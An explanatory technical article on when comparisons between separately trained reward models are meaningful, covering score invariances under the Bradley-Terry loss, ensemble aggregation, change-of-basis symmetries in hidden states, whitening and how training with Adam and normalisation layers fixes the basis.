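# Comparing Separately Trained Reward Models: What Survives a Change of Basis or of Reward Shaping

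## What a reward model is and when a comparison between two is meaningful

A reward model is a trained network that maps a situation, or a prompt and a response to it, to a single number, the score. Developers use the scores to train other AI systems, so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. They also use them to pick the best of several candidate answers without further training the system that produced them. Reward models are needed because people can often recognise good behaviour without being able to write a formula for it. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that designers must usually learn the reward from data even for a robot inserting a peg using camera images. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe reward models as proxies and explain that if the proxy is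 good, a system that maximises its reward also does what its designer wanted.

Reward models can be bad proxies, so people want to compare them. But two reward models trained separately differ in almost every parameter, and usually in the rewards they output. Some of these differences mean that the models rank behaviours differently, while others are arbitrary differences in how the networks represent the same preferences.

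### Rewards on transitions

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. The standard description of its task is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of reaching each next state s′ after taking action a in state s. A reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to each of these transitions. In a thermostat example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the state is the room's temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, such as "on below 70°F, off otherwise".

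An action that earns nothing now may pay off later, so the measure of a policy is its expected return. The return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory (a run of states and actions), with later rewards discounted:

G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The discount γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

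Somebody wrote the thermostat's reward by hand. A reward model is a network that instead estimates R from demonstrations, goals or human preferences. The estimate is not uniquely determined because, as Yu and colleagues note, several distinct rewards may explain the same expert behaviour.

### Scores for a language model's responses

For language models the input is a prompt x and a response y, and the reward model is itself a converted language model. Such a network reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each layer it produces a vector of activations for each token, the hidden state. In the usual design a small linear map, the reward head, turns the final hidden state of the last token into the score:

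r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b

In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a widely used open model, h has 4,096 entries, and the head reduces them to one number. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for inspecting reward models, treats the vector w as the natural axis for interpreting everything the network does to produce the score.

Much of the Markov decision process does not apply here. Lambert lists the changes: prompts come from a dataset, the response does not determine the next prompt, one score covers the whole response, and γ is 1. The return is therefore the score. The policy is the language model in training, and the usual objective is the expected score minus a penalty of λ times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. Other designs include a language model prompted to write out a verdict, though Lambert reports that these tend to score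 lower than ordinary reward models on reward-model benchmarks.

### The Bradley-Terry loss

The typical training example is a pair: two responses to one prompt, and an annotator's choice between them. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, converts two scores into a probability,

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ),

and training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the annotator's actual choice:

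L = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

If the chosen response scores 5 and the rejected one 3, the model assigns probability 0.88 to the annotator's choice, and the loss is about 0.13. If the scores are swapped, the loss is about 2.13. Scores of 105 and 103 also give a loss of about 0.13, because the formula uses only the difference between the scores.

Lambert states this for one constant added to every score. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) observes that the constant can also differ from prompt to prompt, because the loss only compares responses to the same prompt. The training objective therefore doesn't determine whether a score of 5 is high.

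The loss also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling 5 and 3 to 10 and 6, for example, raises the predicted probability from 0.88 to 0.98. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved that unlimited comparisons reveal how much better one option is than another if annotators make errors exactly as the Bradley-Terry formula describes, but reveal only the order if annotators never err. Errors help because people make them more often when two options are close. Skalse and colleagues add that the result relies heavily on the precise form of the errors, which real annotators are unlikely to match.

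In practice, reward models' scales vary widely. Nadaf measured the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses on the same kind of helpfulness pairs and found 6.4 for Skywork's model and 0.08 for ArmoRM, which combines scores for 19 separate objectives. Skywork's gap was eighty times as large, but the two models were right about equally often on a curated set of easy pairs, 93.5% of the time for Skywork's and 94.2% for ArmoRM.

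### Why anyone compares them

The most direct reason to compare two reward models is to check a learned one against a trusted reference. The older method is to train a policy on the learned reward and observe its behavior. Gleave and colleagues object that this takes a lot of computation and can mislead, because training can fail even when the reward is right and succeed even when it is wrong. Suppose a user ranks three reachable states A > B > C, but the model has learned A > C > B. The agent goes to A either way, so the error stays hidden until A is out of reach and the agent goes to C, the user's last choice. Comparing the two reward functions directly would reveal the error before then.

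A trusted reference rarely exists outside benchmarks. When there is none, Gleave and colleagues suggest at least clustering models built with different techniques or data. They reason that a large cluster is more likely to be correct because several methods arrived at it. That argument requires the methods to be independent, but for language models they often are not, so a cluster may reflect little more than a shared base model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading open models and found that their biases differed according to the language model they were built on. Those built on Meta's Llama score words about achievement and autonomy higher, while those built on Google's Gemma score words about relationships higher. They recall a pair from one developer, trained on the same preference data, that were asked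 for the greatest thing ever in one word. The Llama version's answer was "Freedom" and the Gemma version's was "Love".

The same worry motivates comparing the reward models in an ensemble, a group whose combined score should be harder to exploit than any single model's. An ensemble helps only where its members make different mistakes, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that members sharing a pretraining run are too alike. Building an ensemble therefore requires a measure of diversity, and differences in raw scores are a poor one. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes a variance of 3 to 14 across ten reward heads as substantial variability, but adding a different constant to each head's scores for a prompt can increase the variance without changing which response any head prefers.

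Interpretability researchers also compare reward models because they would like to study one closely and apply the findings to others. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *SteerRM*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks hidden states into a large dictionary of features of which few are active at once, to find features in Skywork's model that respond to Markdown formatting such as bold type and list markers. They then switched off the same features in five other reward models. Accuracy rose in all five on the benchmark pairs where the wrong answer has the fancier formatting. But on pairs where the right answer is better formatted, the accuracy of one model, Tulu, fell from 91.9% to 54.2%, and its overall average fell from 66.5% to 60.0%. Features selected on Tulu itself had raised that average to 68.1%. Sun and colleagues conclude that these models share the features but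 differ in how much the features contribute to the score. All six models descend from Llama-3.1-8B, which is why one dictionary fitted them all; the team had to use a different one for a Gemma-based reward model.

### A test for comparisons

A comparison between two reward models is meaningful only if replacing either model with an equivalent one leaves the result unchanged. If A′ is equivalent to A, and B′ to B, a sound measure of difference d must satisfy d(A′, B′) = d(A, B). Temperature comparisons can be tested the same way. Converting 20°C and 10°C to Fahrenheit gives 68 and 50, so the first temperature is still warmer, but its number is no longer twice the other.

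So d must be zero between two models that are equivalent but not identical. A distance that allows this is called a pseudometric, because a metric is zero only between identical things. Gleave and colleagues recommend using a pseudometric for rewards. Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient, because a measure that returned zero for every pair of models would pass it and be useless.

Nadaf's comparison of a gap of 6.4 with one of 0.08 isn't meaningful, because rescaling one model's scores would change their ratio without reversing any preference. Nadaf also measures how far through the network the score gap between two responses first reaches half its final size. On the helpfulness pairs, this happens on average 90% of the way through Skywork's model and 73% of the way through ArmoRM. This comparison is more meaningful because multiplying all the scores by ten, or adding a constant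 to them, doesn't change these figures. Christian and colleagues avoid the scale problem by comparing the ranks of words instead of their scores.

### Equivalent for what?

The test has a gap in it, the word "equivalent". Skalse and colleagues fill it by naming the use. Let g be whatever one wants to compute from a reward function, for example an optimal policy. Two reward functions are equivalent for that purpose if g(R₁) = g(R₂). A source of training data is then good enough if all the reward functions that fit the data perfectly give the same g, however much they differ otherwise. For a model that scores responses, the uses come apart like this:

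| Use of the scores | Add a constant to every response to one prompt | Multiply all scores by a positive constant | Apply any increasing function to the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the best of n responses | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| Predict how often annotators prefer one response | no effect | changes the result | changes the result |
| Find the best policy under a fixed KL penalty | no effect | changes the result | changes the result |
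| Take the minimum or median across an ensemble (one member altered) | can change the result | can change the result | can change the result |

In the KL row, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(r/λ). Adding the same constant to every response's score for a prompt doesn't change this policy, because the constant cancels when the probabilities are normalized. Doubling the scores has the same effect as halving λ, the weight of the penalty.

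Ranking responses by their minimum score across an ensemble can give a different winner when a constant is added to one model's scores. Suppose one model gives responses A and B the scores 2 and 1, and a second model gives them 0 and 3. A cautious developer ranks each response by its lower score, so B wins by 1 to 0. Now add 10 to both of the second model's scores, which doesn't change the Bradley-Terry loss. The lower scores become 2 for A and 1 for B, so A wins, even though each model still prefers the same response by the same margin. Eisenstein and colleagues call the median and minimum "meaningless" in this situation, and they fix it by adding a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of each pair's two scores towards zero. Averaging avoids the problem because the shift raises both responses' averages equally.

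Two reward models that order all responses identically can still differ greatly in how quickly they improve a policy. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that training by policy gradient (the standard method, which shifts the policy towards higher-scoring responses) is slow when reward variance is low, however accurate the reward model. Reward variance is the spread of a model's scores over the responses that the policy is likely to produce. In a simplified setting, a reward model that orders every pair correctly can be arbitrarily slower at improving the policy than one that gets nearly every pair wrong. Part of the difference in variance between models is due to scale, since multiplying scores by c multiplies the variance by c², so Razin and colleagues normalise the scores. Any difference that remains is a real difference between the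 models, but it also depends on the policy, because the same reward model can give widely spread scores to one language model's likely responses and nearly equal scores to another's.

In a Markov decision process, whether two reward functions are equivalent for a given use also depends on the environment. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability. A reward function that gives 1 for both states has the same average as one that gives 0 for the first and 2 for the second, so both produce the same optimal policies. If the probability of the first state rises to 0.9, the averages become 1 and 0.2. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that a reward function equivalent to the true one in the training environment can be wrong by any amount wherever a new environment behaves differently.

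### Two sources of arbitrariness

One source is the network's internal coordinates. If we swap the first and second entries of every final hidden state and swap the matching entries of w, the numbers inside the model change but the score for every input stays the same.

Two reward models can also differ in the reward function itself, assigning different scores throughout, and still lead to the same behaviour. For example, one might add 10 to the score of every response to a given prompt, or a reward on transitions might include a potential-shaping term, which leaves optimal policies unchanged.

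A reward model's scores don't depend on its choice of internal coordinates, but they do depend on an arbitrary choice among equivalent reward functions. Someone comparing only scores can therefore ignore hidden states, but must still decide which changes in score to disregard. Comparing the models' internals is harder because both choices affect the result. For example, Skywork's model and ArmoRM have hidden states of the same length, so one can compute the angle between their head vectors. But swapping two hidden-state entries in one model, along with the matching head weights, would generally change that angle without changing any score.

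## What survives a change of basis inside a network

Swapping two entries of every hidden state, along with the matching weights in the reward head, is the simplest change of basis. Far more drastic ones also leave every score alone. Let D be any invertible matrix, meaning a linear map that another matrix, D⁻¹, can undo. It may rotate the hidden states, stretch them, shear them or blend their entries. Replace each final hidden state h with h′ = Dh, and the head w with w′ = D⁻ᵀw, where D⁻ᵀ is the transpose of D⁻¹. The two changes cancel:

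w′ · h′ = (D⁻ᵀw)ᵀ(Dh) = wᵀD⁻¹Dh = w · h

The bias b stays the same. If the change also shifts every hidden state by a fixed vector t, subtracting w′ · t from the bias restores the scores.

A toy model has two-entry hidden states and the head w = (2, 1). A response with hidden state (3, 1) scores 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7. If D is a 90° anticlockwise rotation, which sends (x, y) to (−y, x), the hidden state becomes (−1, 3), the head becomes (−1, 2), and the score is still 1 + 6 = 7. Every other response keeps its score too. But the cosine between the old and new heads, the usual measure of whether two vectors point the same way, is 0, because 2 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = 0. A researcher with only the two head vectors might conclude that the models reward unrelated things. After a 180° rotation, the cosine would be −1, and the same model would appear to have the opposite preferences.

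For a rotation, D⁻ᵀ equals D, so the head rotates the same way as the hidden states. Other maps move them differently. If D multiplies the first entry by 4, the hidden state becomes (12, 1) and the head becomes (0.5, 1), but the score is still 7.

Language models have the same freedom in their output layer, which multiplies a vector for the context by a vector for each possible next word. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, pointed out that the training objective depends on these vectors only through the probabilities they produce. It therefore does not determine an inner product, the rule that defines lengths and angles. The Bradley-Terry loss does not determine one either, since it depends on h and w only through the scores.

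### Sorting quantities by the changes they survive

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) sorted common measurements by the largest family of transformations that leaves each one unchanged. The table below sorts the quantities that matter in a reward model the same way.

| Quantity | After any invertible map | After a rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, score gaps and the order of responses | same | same |
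| Rank (how many dimensions the hidden states span) | same | same |
| Best accuracy a linear probe can reach | same | same |
| Effect on the score of shifting a hidden state by v (w · v) | same | same |
| Angles between hidden states | can change | same |
| Lengths and distances | can change | same |
| Nearest neighbours | can change | same |
| Principal components (the directions of greatest variation) | can change | same, turned with the hidden states |
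| Value of a single coordinate | can change | can change |
| Cosine between two models' heads, if only one model changes basis | can change | can change |

Stretching one coordinate can change which point is the nearest neighbour. Of the points (1, 0) and (0, 2), the first is closer to the origin, but multiplying all first entries by 4 moves it to (4, 0) and makes the second closer. Uniform rescaling, such as doubling every hidden state and halving the head to compensate, preserves angles and neighbours but changes all the lengths, so a longer head vector doesn't mean that a model has stronger preferences.

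A linear probe is a linear map that a researcher fits to hidden states to read off some property, such as whether a response is true. If w reads the property from h, then D⁻ᵀw reads it equally well from Dh. This holds for the best possible probe, but in practice people often penalise the size of the probe's weights, and Yao and colleagues note that only rotations (with or without a shift) preserve the penalty. Two researchers who fit penalised probes to equivalent versions of a model can thus get probes whose outputs differ on some inputs.

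The last row matters most for comparing reward models. A rotation preserves angles within one model because it applies to every vector in that model. Two separately trained models can be rotated independently, and rotating only one changes the angle between their heads.

### Steering directions and reward heads

Some vectors follow the first half of the transformation rule and others follow the second. The difference between two hidden states is a displacement, for example the average shift when a response gains bold type. Researchers add displacements to hidden states to steer a model. A displacement v transforms as hidden states do, becoming Dv. A probe or reward head is a linear functional that maps a hidden state to a number, and its weight vector w becomes D⁻ᵀw.

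The cosine between a reward model's weight vector w and a hidden-state direction v depends on the basis. Let w = (2, 1) and v = (1, 0). Shifting a hidden state by v raises the score by w · v = 2, and the cosine is 0.89. If we multiply the first entry of every hidden state by 4, v becomes (4, 0), and w must become (0.5, 1) to keep the scores the same. The shift still raises the score by 2, but the cosine is now 0.45. Dividing by 4 instead gives a cosine of 0.99. With a suitable change of basis, the cosine can take any value above 0 and up to 1, so only its sign gives information about the model.

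Yao and colleagues proved that, in two or more dimensions, the only rule that converts functionals into displacements consistently in every basis sends them all to zero. A useful conversion needs something extra, such as a chosen inner product. Under rotations, functionals and displacements transform in the same way, so the problem goes unnoticed wherever people assume ordinary Euclidean geometry. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) call the common practice of adding a probe vector to a hidden state a "type mismatch". In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved that the direction representing a feature and the direction that reads it can be almost perpendicular.

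The gap also appears in real models. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) studied three language models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, using a continuous family of directions that runs from one tuned to separate two classes of text to the plain difference between the class means. The direction that best detected truthfulness moved the models towards true answers only 21–64% as much as the mean difference did, at an equal side effect on unrelated text. The direction that best detected sentiment steered about as well as the mean difference, so the size of the gap depends on the concept.

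One way of converting w into a displacement works in every basis, but it depends on data. It multiplies w by Σ, the covariance matrix of the hidden states, which describes how much they vary in each direction. A change of basis D turns Σ into DΣDᵀ, so Σw becomes DΣw, which is how a displacement transforms. Sadeghi and Becker show that when w is the idealised best separator of two classes, Σw points exactly along the difference between the class means.

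This distinction matters when editing reward models. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) aims to make reward models harder to fool. It starts from pairs in which a model preferred a flawed response to a good one. For each type of flaw, it averages the change in hidden state from the good response to the flawed one, then takes the span of these averages. Finally, it subtracts α times the reward head's projection onto that span from the head. Projection depends on angles, which a change of basis can alter, so the result depends on the basis.

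In the toy model, a change of basis can reverse which response scores higher after the edit. Suppose w = (2, 1), the shift is v = (1, 1), and two responses have hidden states (3, 1) and (1, 3), which score 7 and 5. With α = 1, the edited head is (0.5, −0.5) and the scores become 1 and −1. If, before editing, we multiply the first entries of the hidden states and the shift by 4 and divide the first entry of w by 4, the unedited scores are still 7 and 5, but the edited scores are about −1.6 and 1.6.

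In both versions, however, v no longer affects the score. For any α, the edit multiplies the effect of each targeted shift by 1 − α, whatever the basis. Liu and colleagues selected values of α between 1.10 and 2.50, so the edited heads penalise shifts they used to reward, by 0.1 to 1.5 times the original reward. Across eight reward models, the rate of preferring the good response rose by 21.1 percentage points on the targeted types of flaw. On Skywork's Llama-based model it rose from 65.9% to 84.4%, while on the other types it fell from 91.2% to 89.6%. The edit's effect on everything else, unlike its effect on the targeted shifts, generally depends on the basis. That the loss on other flaws was so small is therefore partly luck, or else evidence that training leaves models in a fairly convenient basis.

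### Cain's experiment

A change of basis can change angles while leaving the outputs the same, but the algebra doesn't establish that the angles change much. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, measured the effect in two small image classifiers. ("Gauge freedom" is a physics term for the freedom to describe the same thing in different ways.) Cain inserted an invertible matrix D after a hidden layer, multiplied the classifier's weights by D⁻¹ to compensate, and compared the hidden states before and after.

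The first network was a two-layer perceptron trained on Digits, a set of small images of handwritten numerals. All its predictions stayed the same, and no output changed by more than about 0.000015, but the cosine between two hidden states changed by 0.133 on average. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the predictions also stayed the same, and the cosine changed by 0.050 on average.

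Cain also listed each image's ten nearest neighbours by cosine before and after the change. In both networks, the two lists had an average Jaccard index (the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items in the two lists together) of 0.72. This means that around 16% of each list changed, since two lists of ten that share eight items have an index of only 0.67. Cain instead interprets the result as about 28% of neighbours changing.

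How much D changes the cosines depends on how unevenly it stretches space. Cain measured this by the condition number, the ratio of D's largest stretch to its smallest. When the condition number is 1, D is a rotation, possibly with uniform rescaling, and the cosines stay the same. In the CIFAR-10 network, a condition number of 20 changed the average cosine by 0.08 and gave about 37% of images a different nearest neighbour.

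These figures show what a matrix inserted by hand can do to two small classifiers, one of them only 68% accurate. Because training did not produce the matrix, the figures don't estimate how much two trained reward models differ. Cain also lists the residual pathways and normalisation layers of large transformers, the networks behind language models, as an open complication. Cain groups two similarity indices, CCA and CKA, as ways to reduce dependence on the basis, but this needs correcting because they remove different amounts of it. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) explain in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, which introduced CKA, that CCA is unaffected by any invertible map, whereas linear CKA is unaffected only by rotations and uniform rescaling.

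Some parts of a transformer do allow a change of basis without an inserted matrix. In an attention layer, the dot product of a query vector and a key vector determines how much one token draws on another. Multiplying all the queries by an invertible matrix and all the keys by its inverse transpose preserves every dot product, and both matrices can be multiplied into the layer's existing weights. Yao and colleagues apply this to KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity. KeyDiff can discard different tokens under two parameter settings that compute the same function. Rotary position encoding, a common way of marking word order, limits which matrices can be used, but some of those still change the cosines. Yao and colleagues propose instead measuring how much the dot products change, on average, when one key replaces another, because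 this quantity is the same for all parameter settings related by such a change of basis.

### Whitening

Another remedy is to fix the coordinates by convention, usually by whitening. Whitening replaces each hidden state h with Σ^(−1/2)h, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states, so that they vary equally in every direction. In Cain's Digits network, the variances along the principal directions ranged from 0.015 to 36.6 before whitening and were all about 1 afterwards. If two versions of a model differ only by a stretch or shear, whitening both gives them the same angles between hidden states.

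For probes and heads, whitening can make cosines far more informative. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* compared probes for truthfulness fitted in different domains, all inside the same model, using a cosine weighted by the covariance of the test data:

cos_Σ(w₁, w₂) = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ × w₂ᵀΣw₂)

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), the cosine between two probes after whitening accounted for 98% of the variation in how well a probe from one domain worked in another, compared with 56% for the plain cosine. The hidden states had 8,192 entries but varied mainly along fewer than 100 directions, so most of the directions that contributed to the plain cosine had little effect on the probes' outputs.

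The formula's numerator is the covariance of the two probes' outputs, and its denominator is the product of their standard deviations, so the formula is the correlation between the outputs. This explains why it is accurate and doesn't depend on the basis. One can compute the same correlation between the scores of two separately trained reward models, even though they share no coordinates, but prompt offsets can still distort it.

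*Provable Affine Identifiability of Nonlinear CCA under Latent Distributional Priors* (2025) explains that whitening removes unequal rescalings and shears but leaves an arbitrary rotation, so the raw heads of two models are still not comparable. If a matrix T whitens the hidden states, so does QT for any rotation Q. *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning* (2026) identifies Σ^(−1/2) as the only symmetric positive-definite choice, which determines the whitening matrix for one set of hidden states. But rotating the hidden states first rotates the whitened coordinates in the same way. If the toy model's hidden states were already white, they would still be white after the 90° turn, and the cosine between the heads (2, 1) and (−1, 2) would still be 0. Removing the rotation requires fitting a map between the two models.

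Whitening also discards information about scale. In the Digits network, it stretches the lowest-variance direction about 49 times as much as the highest-variance one. This gives it a condition number of about 49, and a transformation with a condition number of only 20 changed over a third of the nearest neighbours in the CIFAR-10 network. If the low-variance directions hold noise, whitening magnifies it. But they may hold content instead. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) locates word-level meanings in low-variance directions of language models and finds that the high-variance ones mostly carry syntax.

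A more awkward problem is that whitened vectors look unrelated almost by default. Park, Choe and Veitch had proposed whitening a language model's word vectors so that concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and its gender, become perpendicular. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) reran follow-up experiments that used this method, but substituted categories that should have failed. Words for joy came out roughly perpendicular to sadness, though one would expect them to point in opposite directions. Nonsense categories that lumped together toasters and penguins also came out roughly perpendicular, as did categories in a randomly generated set of word vectors.

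This is partly because the cosine between two random vectors with d entries is typically around 1/√d, or 0.016 for the 4,096 entries of Skywork's hidden states. Cosines near zero are therefore expected by chance, and only a clear departure from zero is evidence of anything. The number of examples also matters. When there are no more vectors than dimensions, whitening can make all of them exactly perpendicular. Whitening Skywork's hidden states using 4,000 responses would generally leave every response equally far from every other, regardless of content.

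### The case against comparing raw directions

Taken together, these facts support an argument that comparing the raw heads or steering vectors of two reward models is meaningless:

1. Training constrains the hidden states and the head only through the scores.
2. Any invertible change of basis, with the matching change to the head, leaves the scores as they were.
3. A property of a model must be the same in every version that computes the same scores.
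4. Training could have produced any of these versions, and the basis of one model gives no information about the basis of the other.
5. The cosine between the two heads could therefore have been anything from −1 to 1 with both models scoring exactly as they do now, so its actual value is uninformative.

The algebra in the second step is correct, at least where the network can absorb the matrix or someone inserts it explicitly. The claim that training depends only on scores is slightly too strong, because many developers use weight decay, a penalty on large weights that changes when a basis is stretched but not when it is rotated.

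One can also object that a developer owns a particular set of weights, and that the angles inside it are facts about those weights. Yao and colleagues accept this, but answer that anyone who attributes such an angle to more than a single training run must first show that it recurs across runs. That demand is fair, but it makes the question an empirical one, which a strict reading of the third step would have ruled out in advance.

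The premise most open to challenge is that training could end in any basis. The algebra shows that equivalent versions of a network exist, not that training is equally likely to reach them. People could record heights in feet or metres, but if everyone in a survey used metres, comparing the raw numbers would be sensible. Kornblith and colleagues argue that gradient descent favours some scalings over others. Reward models with a common ancestor may also inherit its basis. Sun and colleagues transferred a dictionary of features between six descendants of Llama-3.1-8B, and it would have been useless if each model had ended up in an arbitrary basis of its own.

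## How far training fixes the basis

Whether training could have ended in any basis depends on which changes of basis a network's weights can absorb and whether training favours some of the resulting versions of the network. Cain inserted a separate matrix after a hidden layer, and a network's own weights usually can't reproduce the effect of such a matrix.

### What the weights can absorb

Most networks apply a nonlinearity to each entry of a vector separately. ReLU, a common one, replaces negative entries with zero. It turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), which a 90° anticlockwise rotation then turns into (0, 1). Rotating first gives (1, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Because the results differ, applying this rotation to the weights before a ReLU layer and reversing it in the weights after the layer generally changes the network's output. A researcher can still write the activations in rotated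 coordinates without changing the network. Reordering the neurons along with their weights does not change the output, and neither does multiplying one neuron's incoming weights by a positive number (say, 3) and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number.

A reward head reads its hidden states from the residual stream, a vector for each token that every block of a transformer reads from and adds to. A simple block computes F(x) = W_out σ(W_in x), where σ is the nonlinearity. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains why σ does not prevent a rotation Q of the stream. Replace x with Qx, W_in with W_in Qᵀ and W_out with QW_out, and the block computes

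QW_out σ(W_in QᵀQx) = QF(x).

The rotation cancels before the nonlinearity and is reapplied after it. Between blocks, most current models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. A rotation preserves the root mean square, but a stretch or shear generally changes it. *ARO* (2026) points out that the embeddings, all the layers and the output head must share the same rotation of the stream.

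RMSNorm also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, so the choice of axes matters. *QuaRot* (2024) first folds the gains into the neighbouring weights, after which any rotation works. Sweeney (2026) proved in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* that if the gains stay where they are and differ between coordinates, the only rotations that still work are signed permutations, which reorder the coordinates and flip the signs of some. LayerNorm, an older alternative, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, so flipping only some signs changes the output. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows how to rewrite LayerNorm as RMSNorm by moving the subtraction into an adjacent linear layer.

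| Part of the network | Changes of basis the weights can absorb |
|---|---|
| Hidden layer without a nonlinearity | any invertible map |
| ReLU neurons | reordering, and positive rescaling of each neuron |
| Residual stream with RMSNorm, gains in place | reordering and sign flips |
| Residual stream with RMSNorm, gains folded into the next weights | any rotation |
| Residual stream with LayerNorm in its usual form | reordering, and flipping all signs together |

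The residual-stream rows omit uniform rescaling, which normalisation cancels. Sweeney checked the rules on real models. Permitted relabellings changed the outputs of seven models by at most about 0.0001, whereas flipping signs independently in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, changed its outputs by as much as 106.

The reward head usually reads the stream after a final RMSNorm, which allows one more change of basis. Multiplying one of that layer's gains by 4 and dividing the matching head weight by 4 leaves every score the same. The final hidden states can therefore be stretched along the coordinate axes, although the rest of the stream cannot, and this stretching changes the cosine between two heads.

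### Adam and the axes

Plain gradient descent treats rotated versions of a model alike. Rotating the starting weights simply rotates the solution, as Singh (2026) explains in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*. But developers usually train language models with Adam, which scales each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's gradients, so the choice of axes matters. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) found that Adam trained a 124-million-parameter transformer less well when the parameter space was rotated. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) links Adam to the extreme values commonly seen in a few of a language model's hidden-state coordinates. Rotating the gradients before Adam's calculations almost eliminated these values.

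Training could still end with the axes in any order and with any signs, but the claim that it could end in any basis is too strong for rotations in general. Sweeney shows that AdamW, the usual variant of Adam, treats these relabellings (signed permutations) of a model identically, and that no larger family of rotations has this property. If the random starting weights don't favour any coordinate either, all relabellings are equally likely, and a stream with 4,096 entries has 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ × 4096! of them. Coordinate 17 in one model might be minus coordinate 203 in another. The raw cosine between the reward heads of two separately pretrained models therefore remains uninformative, but because of these relabellings rather than arbitrary invertible maps.

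Undoing the relabelling would not make such models match. Sweeney compared Qwen2-1.5B with Qwen2.5-1.5B, two generations of a language model that were pretrained separately. Only 15 of 1,536 coordinates in one model were matched to the same coordinate in the other across all four sets of text, and even the best rotation predicted just 15% of the variance on new text. Some mismatch is expected because the two models compute different functions, but even networks that compute the same function can differ by more than a change of basis.

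### All the solutions of a linear network

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every way a small two-layer linear network can solve one task. An input x produces the hidden state h = W₁x and the output W₂W₁x. Any pair of matrices whose product minimises the squared error on the training data is a solution.

If W₁ and W₂ are a solution, so are QW₁ and W₂Q⁻¹ for any invertible Q. This does not reach every solution, because an invertible map can't change how many dimensions the hidden states span. Some input directions vary without affecting the correct output. A network can drop these, or carry them into the hidden layer, where W₂ gives them zero weight or cancels them. There may also be directions in which the training inputs never vary, and the data don't constrain what the network does with those.

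Braun and colleagues distinguish regions of this solution set by what else the solutions minimise. They describe the hidden states with a similarity matrix, HᵀH, which contains the dot product of the hidden states for every pair of inputs. Rotating the hidden states doesn't change this matrix. In the table below, "size" means the sum of squared entries.

| Solutions | Minimise, besides the error | Similarity matrix | Most robust to |
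|---|---|---|---|
| General | nothing | almost arbitrary | neither kind of noise in particular |
| Least-squares | size of W₂W₁ | almost arbitrary | noise in the inputs |
| Minimum-representation-norm | size of the hidden states plus size of W₂ | determined by the data | noise in the weights |
| Minimum-weight-norm | size of W₁ plus size of W₂ | determined by the data | noise in the inputs, and also in the weights if the inputs are white |

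To see why the similarity matrix can be almost anything, write the least-squares map from inputs to outputs as USVᵀ, its singular value decomposition. V picks out the relevant input directions, the diagonal matrix S gives their strengths, and U sends them to the outputs. In general and least-squares solutions the hidden states are

H = Q√S VᵀX + Γ₁PᵢX,

where X holds the inputs and Pᵢ keeps only their irrelevant part. Q can be any matrix that doesn't merge relevant directions, so it can stretch and shear them freely. Γ₁ can add nearly anything from the irrelevant part, provided that W₂ can still separate the two and cancel the addition. Braun and colleagues demonstrated this freedom on 16 items arranged in a tree, where a pea, for example, is alive, a plant and a vegetable. They found weights for which the hidden states together form the shape of an elephant while the network still places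 every item correctly.

Minimising the weights removes most of this freedom. Suppose a signal passes through one weight in each layer, and the two weights must multiply to 4. Weights of 4 and 1 have a total size of 17, but 2 and 2 have a total size of 8, which is the minimum. Stretching the hidden state would upset that balance, and carrying irrelevant information would take extra weight. A rotation costs nothing. The minimum-weight-norm solutions are therefore

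W₁ = R√S Vᵀ and W₂ = U√S Rᵀ,

where the columns of R are any perpendicular unit vectors. R cancels in the similarity matrix, which becomes XᵀVSVᵀX and depends only on the data. Two networks of this type can differ by a rotation, and in nothing else that a comparison of hidden states could detect.

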